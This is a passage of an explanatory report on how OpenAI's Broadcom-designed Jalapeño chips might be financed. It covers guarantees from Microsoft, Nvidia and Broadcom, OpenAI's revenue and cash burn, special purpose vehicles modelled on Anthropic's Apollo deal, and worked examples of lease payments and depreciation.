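At the reported price, Microsoft would pay about $7.2 billion and Broadcom would have to finance the other $10.8 billion. Kawa mentions in *OpenAI’s massive custom chip deal with Broadcom is reportedly facing financing difficulties* that OpenAI could instead find other buyers. Broadcom therefore seems to have wanted a dependable buyer more than it wanted Microsoft in particular.

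Few buyers would have been as reassuring as Microsoft. A person involved in the talks said a commitment from Microsoft would make Broadcom confident of getting its money back, because Microsoft has excellent credit and decades of experience with data centres. That experience matters because chips generate no revenue until someone installs them and keeps them running. Microsoft would also have given Jalapeño an alternative user, which it otherwise lacks.

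In an internal message, OpenAI executive Sachin Katti called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" and a long-term drag, The Decoder reported. Microsoft, a competitor, would own the chips that OpenAI had designed and would presumably want a profit on renting them to OpenAI.

Katti still wanted to go ahead, partly because the arrangement would apply only to the first chip, Jalapeño. Once it had run for a year or two, lenders would know how reliable it was, and OpenAI might get better terms for later chips. OpenAI also saw a strategic benefit, probably the chance to depend less on Nvidia.

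Broadcom's shares fell about 3% after the report but soon regained most of the loss. Around the same time, SoftBank had to settle for a $6 billion loan against its OpenAI stake instead of the $10 billion it had planned, because lenders could not reliably value a private company.

### Whether Microsoft agreed

There appears to be no public confirmation that Microsoft agreed to buy the chips. According to the memo, Microsoft might refuse, and the financing terms would then change.

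The best evidence of Microsoft's involvement came on 24 June, when OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño and Broadcom's Hock Tan said the companies would deploy it in data centres "with Microsoft and other partners", starting in 2026. Axios reported that Broadcom expected the first chips to be in commercial use there by the end of the year. Tan's remark does not show that Microsoft bought any chips, because a data centre operator can charge to house chips that somebody else owns. The Decoder's coverage of the launch still described the 40% purchase as a reported demand by Broadcom.

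Microsoft had reason to help. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft would draw on OpenAI's chip work for its own designs (Nusca, 2025, *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own*). But it could benefit from that work without buying 40% of the first batch. Microsoft already relied heavily on OpenAI as a customer, and renting it another $7.2 billion of equipment would have added to that risk.

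By June, Broadcom still had a contractual commitment for the same 1.3 GW first phase, and it had launched the AI XPV Platform with OpenAI among the intended users. Microsoft may have agreed privately, or OpenAI may have found another buyer. Broadcom seems more likely to have replaced its original plan with one that used money from Apollo, Blackstone and other lenders, since it was approaching them on OpenAI's behalf by October.

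### How a stronger company's credit replaces OpenAI's

Lenders price a loan by how likely the company ultimately responsible for it is to repay. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's lack of a credit rating from the major agencies makes borrowing expensive (cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If a company with better credit promises to repay the loan, lenders can base the price on that company's credit instead.

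Suppose a lender lends $100 for chips, and OpenAI has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year. If the lender could then sell the chips for only $50, its expected loss would be 5% of $50, or $2.50. It would have to charge at least 2.5 percentage points more interest than it would charge a borrower certain to repay.

Suppose another company, with a 0.2% chance of defaulting, guarantees the whole loan. The lender then loses money only if both companies fail, which cannot be more likely than the guarantor failing. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.2% of $50, or 10 cents. The guarantee is worth about 2.4 percentage points of interest, which would save OpenAI about $430 million a year on an $18 billion loan. The probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why a guarantee can matter more than the quality of the chips.

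Microsoft's proposed purchase would have had a similar effect. Broadcom would have received cash for 40% of the chips, with no need for a loan against them. If Microsoft had borrowed to pay for them, its lenders would have looked at Microsoft's credit. Microsoft itself would have relied on OpenAI's rent.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss if OpenAI stops paying |
|---|---|
| Broadcom lends OpenAI the money | Broadcom |
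| Microsoft buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Outside lenders provide the money without a guarantee | The lenders |
| Outside lenders provide the money and Broadcom guarantees part of it | Broadcom up to the limit of its guarantee, then the lenders |

Each arrangement moves the risk to a different company, which will want something in return. Microsoft could charge more rent, and Broadcom could charge a fee or treat the guarantee as a cost of selling chips.

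A guarantee is also worth less if the guarantor is likely to be in trouble at the same time as the borrower. Broadcom expects OpenAI to be its second-largest customer for custom chips in 2028, and a slump in demand for AI would hurt both companies. Microsoft has large businesses outside AI, so it would probably be better able to honor a guarantee in a slump.

OpenAI has relied on its partners' credit for some time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) quotes a senior OpenAI executive on the strategy: "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" At the time, OpenAI had little debt of its own and had not drawn on a $4 billion credit line from several US banks. Its suppliers and their lenders bore most of the financial burden.

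Large technology companies can also support OpenAI by buying its shares. The cash reassures lenders to OpenAI's suppliers, as The Information has pointed out, and the investors do not have to count it as capital expenditure. But it protects lenders less than a guarantee would, because OpenAI can spend it on something else before the loan is due.

### Nvidia's guarantee for a data centre in Ohio

The largest known example of a stronger company's credit standing in for OpenAI's involves Nvidia. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was discussing guarantees of roughly $250 billion, according to GDN Online's *Nvidia may offer $250bn to OpenAI for data centre*. The guarantees would help OpenAI lease a 10 GW campus in southern Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. The Next Web's *Nvidia may guarantee $250bn so OpenAI can afford the data centre* explains that OpenAI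 lacks an investment-grade rating, so lenders could price the debt on Nvidia's credit instead. OpenAI would borrow more cheaply, but Nvidia would be exposed if nobody repaid the debt, as Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) notes.

On 17 August, Nvidia announced a guarantee of up to $105 billion, according to the Reuters journalists Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. That is $145 billion less than the $250 billion discussed in the talks.

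Investors' reaction may have encouraged Nvidia to promise less. Its shares fell about 4.5% during the day the July report appeared (Fortune, 2026). But the project's smaller size may explain most of the reduction. A $250 billion guarantee for 10 GW is $25 billion per gigawatt, and $105 billion for the Ohio site's initial 4.25 GW is almost the same rate. This explanation is uncertain because Nvidia has not said whether the guarantee also covers a later expansion to 8 GW.

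Nvidia's guarantee covers part of OpenAI's rent and power payments and sets a minimum value for the site. If OpenAI defaults, the owner will try to lease the site to someone else or sell it, and Nvidia will make up any shortfall below the minimum. For example, if the minimum were $60 and the owner recovered $45, Nvidia would owe $15. Nvidia has not promised to cover the project's full cost or everything OpenAI owes.

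The agreement is a useful precedent for Broadcom because it shows that a chip supplier will put its own credit behind OpenAI. But Nvidia is mainly supporting a site with land, buildings and power, which should be useful for decades. OpenAI is leasing the site for 20 years, and Nvidia expects to install several generations of chips there. A promise about the value of Jalapeño chips would probably be riskier per dollar covered, since the chips are likely to lose value much faster.

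Nvidia will also be the only chip supplier at the Ohio site, so OpenAI cannot put Jalapeño there. OpenAI will need other data centres for Broadcom's chips while paying rent in Ohio, where the first 800 megawatts should open in 2028. Broadcom plans to deliver more than 5 gigawatts that same year. If OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia and any lenders for the Broadcom chips could face losses at the same time.

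### OpenAI's revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI's sales are growing quickly, but it is spending far more than it earns. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026) reports the 2024 and 2025 figures below from audited accounts that the *Financial Times* obtained. The exception is the 2025 cash burn (cash used beyond what a company brings in), which comes from *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). The revenue and cash burn figures for 2026 and 2027 are OpenAI's own expectations, reported by The Information and the *Financial Times*. The operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 is an actual result, according to the *Financial Times*.

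| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13 billion | $35 billion expected | $105 billion forecast |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $13.5 billion in the third quarter alone | — |
| Cash burn | — | $8.5 billion | $45 billion expected | $40 billion forecast |

Lenders will care more about OpenAI's cash burn than its reported losses. The operating loss for 2025 was much larger than the cash burn because it included non-cash costs, such as employees' shares and Microsoft computing credits. The reported net loss was larger still, at $38.5 billion, but most of that came from a one-off accounting charge when OpenAI changed its corporate structure.

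OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half of 2026, and the company now expects to burn about 80% more cash this year than the $25 billion it forecast in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Recent revenue is harder to judge because OpenAI and the press have used several measures. At the start of October, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, put annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at nearly $70 billion. A few days later, the *Financial Times* cited investor documents showing about $50 billion. Blake attributes the gap to different counting methods, and sales had not collapsed in between. The lower figure fits better with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate.

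OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below its target, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources. They blamed the disappointing launch of the GPT-6.2 model and said customers had not increased their spending. The revenue figure is partly a projection because it combines income from active subscriptions with an estimate of a year's usage based on recent data, as Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity.

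Two flat months matter more because the forecast for 2027 is ambitious. To earn $105 billion over the year from a starting annual rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by almost 12% every month and finish 2027 at an annual rate of about $190 billion. It has grown that fast before, when its annualised revenue rose by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or more than 14% a month.

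The cash forecast depends on that growth. Revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply spending of roughly $145 billion in 2027, up from about $80 billion in 2026. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn about $95 billion. OpenAI would probably cut some spending first, and serving fewer customers would cost less, but it would still have to make the payments required by its contracts.

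### How much money OpenAI can raise

OpenAI has a large reserve. In March 2026, investors agreed to put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

It is not clear how much of the $130 billion is cash. At the end of 2025, cash made up nearly half of OpenAI's total assets of just over $50 billion. Some of the March money may also have been unpaid, because SoftBank was paying in instalments and issuing bonds to fund its next one. At the rate forecast for 2027, the full $130 billion would last about three years, but if only half were available to spend, it would last less than 20 months.

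OpenAI has found it harder to raise more money. In late September it was discussing a new round of at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but it later reduced the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors sent $11 billion on 6 November. OpenAI hoped to raise up to $9 billion more. At the start of December it was still trying to close the round and had given investors extra time.

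OpenAI could raise much more by listing on the stock market. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and some executives and investors then expected it to go public in the autumn. Altman has since ruled out listing in 2026, saying OpenAI needed time to adapt to more capable AI without the pressure of being newly public. The company now plans to list in 2027. Two of its investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved quickly.

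Anthropic's deals may be a poor guide to OpenAI's because Anthropic is in a stronger financial position. It raised more than $100 billion around its November listing, and its operating loss in the previous quarter was $567 million, while OpenAI's was about 24 times as large. Lenders agreed to Anthropic's October financing before the listing, but they could already expect it.

OpenAI needs more than its current reserve. In a July presentation, it projected a cash shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Even if the $130 billion reserve were all cash and OpenAI completed the $20 billion round, it would still have to find about $80 billion by 2030, less any instalments still owed to it from March. This assumes that no more than $45 billion of the five-year shortfall had built up by the end of September.

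### What OpenAI has promised to buy

Published totals for OpenAI's computing commitments range from $665 billion to $1.4 trillion. The higher totals include plans that OpenAI has announced but may not be obliged to carry out.

| Total | Reported in | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Announced deals for computing power over eight years |
| More than $1.15 trillion | April 2026 | Deals with seven suppliers |
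| About $665 billion | July 2026 | Purchase commitments that OpenAI does not record as debt |
| $750 billion | December 2026 | Computing commitments through 2030 |

The $665 billion figure is probably the best guide to what OpenAI had contracted to buy by the spring. It comes from The Information's review of OpenAI's finances, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* summarises. At the end of March, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. Its capital spending for the quarter was only $46 million, because other companies built and owned most of the equipment it used.

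One of OpenAI's firmest commitments is to buy cloud computing from Microsoft. OpenAI says it "has contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services". It paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, roughly half of its total spending that year.

The Broadcom programme is much less firm. PitchBook (2026), a private-investment data company, counts $350 billion for Broadcom in its April tally, more than for any other supplier. That is nearly twice the $180 billion reported for chip production and seems to be based on $35 billion for each of the 10 gigawatts. But Broadcom has described only the 1.3 GW for 2027 as a contractual commitment, and those chips would cost about $18 billion. OpenAI could presumably delay or cancel much of the rest.

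PitchBook also warns that OpenAI owes Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue it then expected for that year. OpenAI's newer forecast of $105 billion makes this look less alarming, but its sales in November were running at only $50 billion a year. PitchBook points out that OpenAI's commitments won't shrink if its revenue falls.

OpenAI's commitments also overlap in time, so lenders for Broadcom's chips would rely on the same OpenAI revenue as Microsoft, Oracle and the owners of the Ohio site. A total of those commitments through 2030 does not show how much OpenAI must pay each year, or which contracts it could renegotiate if it ran short of money.

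### How lenders might judge OpenAI

Lenders have some reasons to finance OpenAI. The company expects its 2026 revenue to be almost ten times its 2024 revenue, and it had no debt in March. Investors have put large sums into it and valued it at more than $1 trillion, so it could sell new shares to pay its lenders. A $50 billion loan would be 4% of its latest valuation.

Jalapeño's purpose also helps OpenAI's case with lenders. OpenAI would use the chips to serve customers, and the direct cost of doing so fell from about 73% of revenue in 2024 to 58% in 2025. Its biggest expense in 2025 was research and development, at $19.2 billion. In a crisis, it could postpone training new models and keep paying for the chips that bring in revenue.

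This argument has limits, because customers might leave if OpenAI stopped improving its models. The weak reception of GPT-6.2 apparently held back sales within weeks. OpenAI's valuation also gives lenders little protection, because they can't force shareholders to put in more money, and shareholders would be least willing to do so when OpenAI was struggling to pay. OpenAI's difficulty closing a $20 billion round suggests that shareholders are already less patient than they were in March.

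OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, and its cash forecast for 2026 was wrong by $20 billion within ten months. Every new supplier deal adds another company with a claim on its cash. On these numbers, a lender would find it hard to justify a large loan that depended on OpenAI alone at an ordinary interest rate.

The payments on the chips themselves look manageable if OpenAI hits its targets. Assuming a five-year repayment period and 6% interest, OpenAI would owe about $11.9 billion a year on $50 billion. That is 11% of the revenue it forecasts for 2027, but 24% of a year's revenue at November's rate. On $30 billion, it would owe $7.1 billion a year, or 7% and 14% of those revenue figures. Some of the payments would replace money that OpenAI would otherwise spend on renting Nvidia chips.

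Revenue in the first half of 2027 will probably best settle the disagreement. Annualised revenue should be close to $100 billion by the end of June if OpenAI is on course for $105 billion, but if it is still near $50 billion, the sceptics will have been right about the commitments. Lenders would also want to see how much unrestricted cash OpenAI holds, whether it keeps its 2027 cash burn near $40 billion, and what it must pay its suppliers each year to 2030. A public listing document should contain much of this information, though lenders in private talks may have seen it already.

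The October reports name no guarantor for OpenAI. If Broadcom takes that role, as it did for Anthropic, it will accept a risk that it tried to share with Microsoft in May, possibly on more debt. Jalapeño's good test results in August may have made Broadcom more willing. Since the talks became public, news of OpenAI's flat revenue and higher cash burn has given lenders a stronger reason to insist on a guarantee.

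## How a separate company buys the chips and leases them out

In June 2026, investors led by Apollo agreed to provide about $35 billion for chips that Anthropic would use. A special purpose vehicle, rather than Anthropic, borrowed the money to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. The deal was the first under the AI XPV Platform, so an OpenAI financing may follow the same pattern.

### The AI XPV Platform

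Broadcom launched the platform on 9 June with Apollo and the credit and insurance arm of Blackstone as its first investors. The platform is meant to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI developers "including Anthropic and OpenAI", according to the launch announcement that Apollo published.

The platform is a framework for a series of deals. Its investors have not put up the money for all 20 gigawatts, which would take nearly $700 billion at the price of the June deal. Each new deal needs its own lease and lenders, and the announcement contains no promise to lend to OpenAI. But OpenAI could become one of the platform's largest users. Broadcom plans to deliver more than 6 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027 and 2028, almost a third of the platform's target.

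Outside financing helps Broadcom because it can't easily wait five years for its customers to pay. Broadcom reported that its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended on 3 May. At that rate, paying for Anthropic's equipment itself would have used up about ten months of cash. Broadcom had also committed to buying $128 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory, with nearly all of the payments due in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years.

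### Who paid for Anthropic's chips

The vehicle raised $34.5 billion of debt in three tranches, plus $800 million of equity, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Communications Today reprinted the Bloomberg story as *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Buyers | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
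| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's Athene | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not named | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo | No |

The *Financial Times* also put A1 at about $6 billion, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. If Treasuries yielded 4%, the average rate across the three tranches would be about 6%.

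Atlas is effectively the vehicle's owner, but its stake is only about 2% of the total. If the vehicle had to sell the chips soon after buying them, a price 3% below cost would wipe out Atlas's stake, and a price 15% below cost would also leave the B lenders with nothing. Used chips could easily lose that much value, so the lenders are relying mainly on Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's support.

B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders because they have no support from Broadcom and are repaid later. The gap is therefore only an upper limit on what Broadcom's support is worth to investors, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out.

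The B tranche also shows that some investors would accept Anthropic's credit without a guarantee. It is less clear whether anyone would lend to an OpenAI vehicle on the same terms, because OpenAI is losing far more money than Anthropic and its chips have no obvious second user. An OpenAI deal might need a smaller junior tranche, a higher interest rate on that tranche, or a larger contribution from the owner.

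In the June deal, Apollo sponsors the vehicle, owns the equity that takes the first loss and buys some of the senior debt, as Cape Fear Advisors explains in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Apollo can therefore lose money on both the equity and the senior debt if Anthropic stops paying.

### From the first payment to the last

On 8 June Broadcom arranged for an "investor partner" to take on agreements to buy AI racks, along with the leases under which a customer would use them. The vehicle therefore had a customer before it had any chips. Broadcom does not name either party in its note on the transaction, but Cape Fear Advisors identify them as Apollo and Anthropic from other public documents.

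If Broadcom follows the same order with OpenAI, it will first agree on the purchase and lease terms and then transfer them to a separate company. The 1.3 GW that OpenAI has contracted for 2027 would be a natural starting point, though nobody has reported such a plan.

The lenders in the June deal pay out the money in installments. Epoch AI expects about 16 payments, averaging roughly $2.2 billion each, over a little more than a year. About $24 billion should have gone out by the summer of 2027. In its statement on the deal, Apollo (2026) describes the money as committed over a "multi-year draw schedule", so the last payments may come later than Epoch AI expects.

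Paying in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the number of racks that lenders could seize. The vehicle also avoids paying interest on money it can't use yet.

With each payment, the vehicle buys more racks of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Broadcom helps to design. Cape Fear Advisors say the vehicle pays Google for them. Google would have no such role in an OpenAI deal, so the vehicle would presumably pay Broadcom, which would then pay its manufacturers.

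Anthropic leases the racks for five years and installs them at sites run by Fluidstack, a data centre company. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and gradually repay the debt. If the rent doesn't cover everything, the A1 and A2 lenders are paid before the B lenders, and Atlas gets whatever remains.

| Party | What it owns | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | The debt and a claim on the racks | The rest of the $34.5 billion, as racks arrive |
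| Atlas | The vehicle | Nothing reported beyond its $800 million |
| The vehicle | The racks and the right to collect rent | Interest and repayments to lenders |
| Anthropic | The right to use the racks for five years | Rent |
| Broadcom | No reported stake in the vehicle | Up to $29 billion if Anthropic defaults |

The vehicle still owns the racks when the lease ends. It can sell them or lease them again, and any money left after the debt is repaid goes to Atlas. Bloomberg reported that the debt depends mainly on lease payments but also on the chips' unknown long-term value. That could mean five years of rent will not repay all the debt, or only that lenders would need to sell the chips after a default.

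If Anthropic misses payments for long enough, the vehicle can sell the racks, or Broadcom can take over the lease. If a sale doesn't raise enough to repay the senior lenders, Broadcom covers the shortfall, up to its $29 billion limit.

### Paying the rent with more debt

Anthropic's stock market listing documents describe another way to pay for chips. Under an agreement effective from 31 March 2026, Broadcom committed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, but only in place of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it under an equipment lease, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. This agreement is separate from the October financing, which also included $42 billion of senior debt.

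The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds this interest to the amount owed instead of collecting it in cash each quarter, so a $100 rent bill would grow to about $119 after two years at 9%.

It is unclear whether the notes apply to the racks in the June deal. The amounts would fit, because repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6% takes about $41 billion. But the vehicle's lenders expect cash, so if Anthropic paid the rent with notes, Broadcom or someone else would have to supply the cash.

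A similar arrangement could appeal to OpenAI, which expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, because OpenAI could install chips immediately and start paying for them once they were earning revenue. But OpenAI would owe more in the end, and Broadcom would be lending it money, which Broadcom was reluctant to do without Microsoft in May.

### Why the debt doesn't count as the developer's

Under American accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it meets two conditions, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It must control the activities that most affect the vehicle's results, and it must stand to bear the vehicle's losses or receive its benefits. A developer that only rents the chips would normally not meet both conditions, so the loan stays in the vehicle's accounts.

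The lease does appear in the developer's accounts. Once it starts, the developer records the right to use the chips as an asset and the present value of the rent as a liability. Present value is what a future payment is worth today, after allowing for interest.

For OpenAI, this liability could be almost as large as the loan. If it owed enough rent to repay $50 billion over five years at 5.75% interest, the present value of that rent would be $50 billion when discounted at the same rate, or about $46 billion when discounted at 8.5%. OpenAI's accounts would show most of the obligation, but as a lease rather than a loan.

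The obligation is harder to see before the lease starts. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Those leases cover far more than Broadcom's chips, but they show how little of a developer's future spending may appear in its current accounts.

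The vehicle also separates the chips from OpenAI's other debts. If OpenAI ran out of money, the vehicle would still own the racks, so OpenAI's other creditors should not be able to take them. In return, the vehicle's lenders would have a weaker claim on everything else OpenAI owns. Epoch AI argues that investors find such a vehicle easier to assess because it has one set of assets and one main source of income.

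The lawyers seem to have designed the June vehicle much like a securitisation, in which investors buy debt repaid from a pool of future payments. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) lists specialists in structured finance, restructuring and risk retention among Apollo's advisers. Under risk-retention rules, firms that package debt for investors must keep some of the risk.

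This arrangement depends on a lease that the customer can't easily cancel. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but that either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after early 2027. A lender could hardly base a five-year loan on agreements like these. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are much firmer because they require minimum payments no matter how much capacity Anthropic uses. OpenAI's lenders would presumably insist on similar terms.

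### What OpenAI might pay each year

The following example is hypothetical, since the terms of OpenAI's financing are unknown. It assumes that a vehicle borrows the whole price of the chips, that OpenAI's rent exactly repays the loan, and that OpenAI makes one equal payment at the end of each year. If L is the loan, r the annual interest rate and n the number of years, the yearly payment is:

L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

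At 5.75%, the rate on the A2 tranche, the first year's interest on $50 billion is $2.875 billion, which is the top of the formula. The bottom, for a five-year term, is 1 − 1.0575⁻⁵, or about 0.244. The annual payment is therefore $11.8 billion. OpenAI would pay $58.9 billion in total, including $8.9 billion of interest.

| Interest rate and term | Yearly payment on $50 billion | Yearly payment on $30 billion |
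|---|---|---|
| 5.75%, five years | $11.8 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 7%, five years | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 8.5%, five years | $12.7 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 5.75%, four years | $14.3 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 8.5%, four years | $15.3 billion | $9.2 billion |

The length of the loan affects the yearly payment more than the interest rate does. Raising the rate from 5.75% to 8.5%, the junior rate in the June deal, adds about 8% to the yearly payment, while cutting the term from five years to four adds 22%. If lenders doubted that Jalapeño would still be useful in its fifth year, they might lend for only four, which could cost OpenAI an extra $2.6 billion a year on a $50 billion loan at the same interest rate. OpenAI would pay less interest in total, but it would need the cash sooner, while it was still making large losses.

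Actual rent would differ from these figures. Quarterly payments would reduce the yearly total on the $50 billion loan to about $11.6 billion, because OpenAI would repay some of the debt earlier. The first year's rent would also be lower if the racks arrived in stages. The vehicle's running costs and its owner's profit would raise the rent.

The rent could also be lower if the lenders agreed to leave part of the loan unpaid until the end. With $10 billion still due after five years, OpenAI would pay $10 billion a year instead of $11.8 billion. The vehicle would then have to raise the last $10 billion by selling the chips, leasing them again or borrowing more.

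These figures exclude buildings and electricity. For Anthropic's expansion, five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. That is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. At $18 billion per gigawatt for chips, $50 billion would buy 2.8 GW of OpenAI's equipment, and building data centres for it could require another $30 billion of debt.

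### Where the arrangement can fail

Late chips are the easiest problem for lenders to handle. If they release money only as racks arrive, a factory delay means they have lent less, and the racks already delivered still back the loans. OpenAI would lose computing capacity, and Broadcom would have to wait for its revenue. Most of OpenAI's 2027 chips are due near the end of that year, so even a short delay could push many of the payments into 2028.

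A data centre without power is more serious, because the vehicle may already have bought the racks. It would owe about $240 million a month in interest if it had borrowed $50 billion at 5.75%. OpenAI would pay for idle equipment if its rent started when the racks were delivered. If rent started only when they were switched on, the vehicle would have no income until then, and its owner would lose money first. The owner's stake would probably be small, so lenders would have good reason to demand a cash reserve or rent from delivery.

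Other companies bear some of this risk in Anthropic's expansion. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to fund finishing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as TeraWulf delivers each one, and Google backs those payments if Fluidstack defaults. These promises protect the lenders who financed the buildings, but they don't necessarily cover interest on chips that are waiting for a building. OpenAI's chip lenders would want to know who must finish each site and what happens to the rent if the site is late.

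The debt could also last longer than the lease. Suppose a vehicle had six years to repay $50 billion, but OpenAI leased the chips for only five. The yearly payment would fall to $10.1 billion, but the vehicle would still owe $9.5 billion when the lease ended. It would have to persuade OpenAI to extend the lease, find another customer or sell the chips for at least that much. Any loss would fall first on the owner, then on the junior lenders.

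Broadcom's support might not help if a customer makes every payment and then returns the chips, because the customer would not have defaulted. In the June deal, the support covers Anthropic's lease obligations over five years and takes effect if Anthropic defaults.

Chips may also lose value faster than the vehicle repays its loan. The table compares the balance on the $50 billion loan, repaid over five years at 5.75%, with the resale value of chips that cost $50 billion. Both rates of decline are illustrative because Jalapeño has no resale market.

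| End of year | Still owed | Chips' value if it falls 20% a year | Chips' value if it falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $41.1 billion | $40.0 billion | $30.0 billion |
| 2 | $31.7 billion | $32.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 3 | $21.7 billion | $25.6 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 4 | $11.1 billion | $20.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $16.4 billion | $3.9 billion |

If the chips lost 20% of their value each year, selling them would repay nearly all of the debt at any point. If they lost 40% a year, the shortfall would be largest after two years, at $13.7 billion. If OpenAI defaulted then, and 13% of the debt was junior as in the June deal, the junior lenders would lose the $4.1 billion they were still owed. Broadcom would bear the other $9.5 billion if it had given the same kind of support as in that deal. Otherwise, the senior lenders would bear it.

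As long as OpenAI keeps paying, the lenders lose nothing when the chips age. OpenAI bears that cost, because it would owe the same rent in the fifth year even if newer chips did the work far more cheaply. It might also have buildings to fill long after the chip leases end. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and data centre contracts run for 20, as does OpenAI's Ohio lease. A developer with such long commitments has to keep finding money for new chips.

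The 40% column is probably the better guide to what lenders would recover after a default. OpenAI is most likely to stop paying when demand for AI is weak, and other companies would then have less reason to buy its used chips.

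## What Broadcom promises lenders if the customer stops paying

Broadcom has not published a guarantee for OpenAI's debt, but it gave one for each of Anthropic's two chip financings.

### The June backstop

Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed in June, describes the first promise in a one-paragraph note to the accounts. Broadcom agreed to back "the customer's lease obligations over 5-year terms". The amount at risk grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as the customer pays its rent. It cannot exceed $29 billion.

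That cap is slightly lower than the $30 billion of senior debt in the deal, probably because the vehicle will start repaying its lenders before the last racks arrive. If it borrowed the $30 billion in five quarterly instalments of $6 billion and repaid each over five years at 5.75%, its senior debt would peak at about $27.4 billion, because it would have repaid part of the first four instalments by the time it borrowed the last. Bank of America's analysts, using their own schedule, estimate that Broadcom's exposure will peak at about $26 billion in September 2027.

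After a default, Broadcom could reduce what it owes by taking over the lease or arranging a sale of the racks. It would lose the full $29 billion only if the customer defaulted at the worst moment and the racks were worthless. Taking over the lease or selling the racks would help less with Jalapeño, which has no second user so far.

The note does not define a default or give a deadline for Broadcom to pay, and lenders would care about both.

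### The October promise

For the second Anthropic deal, Broadcom promised the vehicle "residual value support". Residual value is what equipment is still worth at a later date. The support is "for the amount equivalent to the first lien portion of the financing", according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).

The companies did not publish the amount of senior debt, but two people familiar with the deal told Reuters it was about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. Broadcom's maximum exposure is therefore about 50% larger than in June, although it covers a smaller share of the financing than the 82% it covered then. The Reuters story, published by KSL as *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, describes Broadcom's support as effectively a significant guarantee.

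Meta has already used a residual value guarantee for a data centre, for which a separate vehicle raised nearly $30 billion. Meta promised to pay if it left the project before a certain date. The Information reported that S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky but rated the deal A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, because of Meta's backing.

In that deal, the company using the building also guaranteed its value. OpenAI could not do the same for its chips, because its guarantee would be only as good as its own credit.

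### Guaranteeing payments and guaranteeing value

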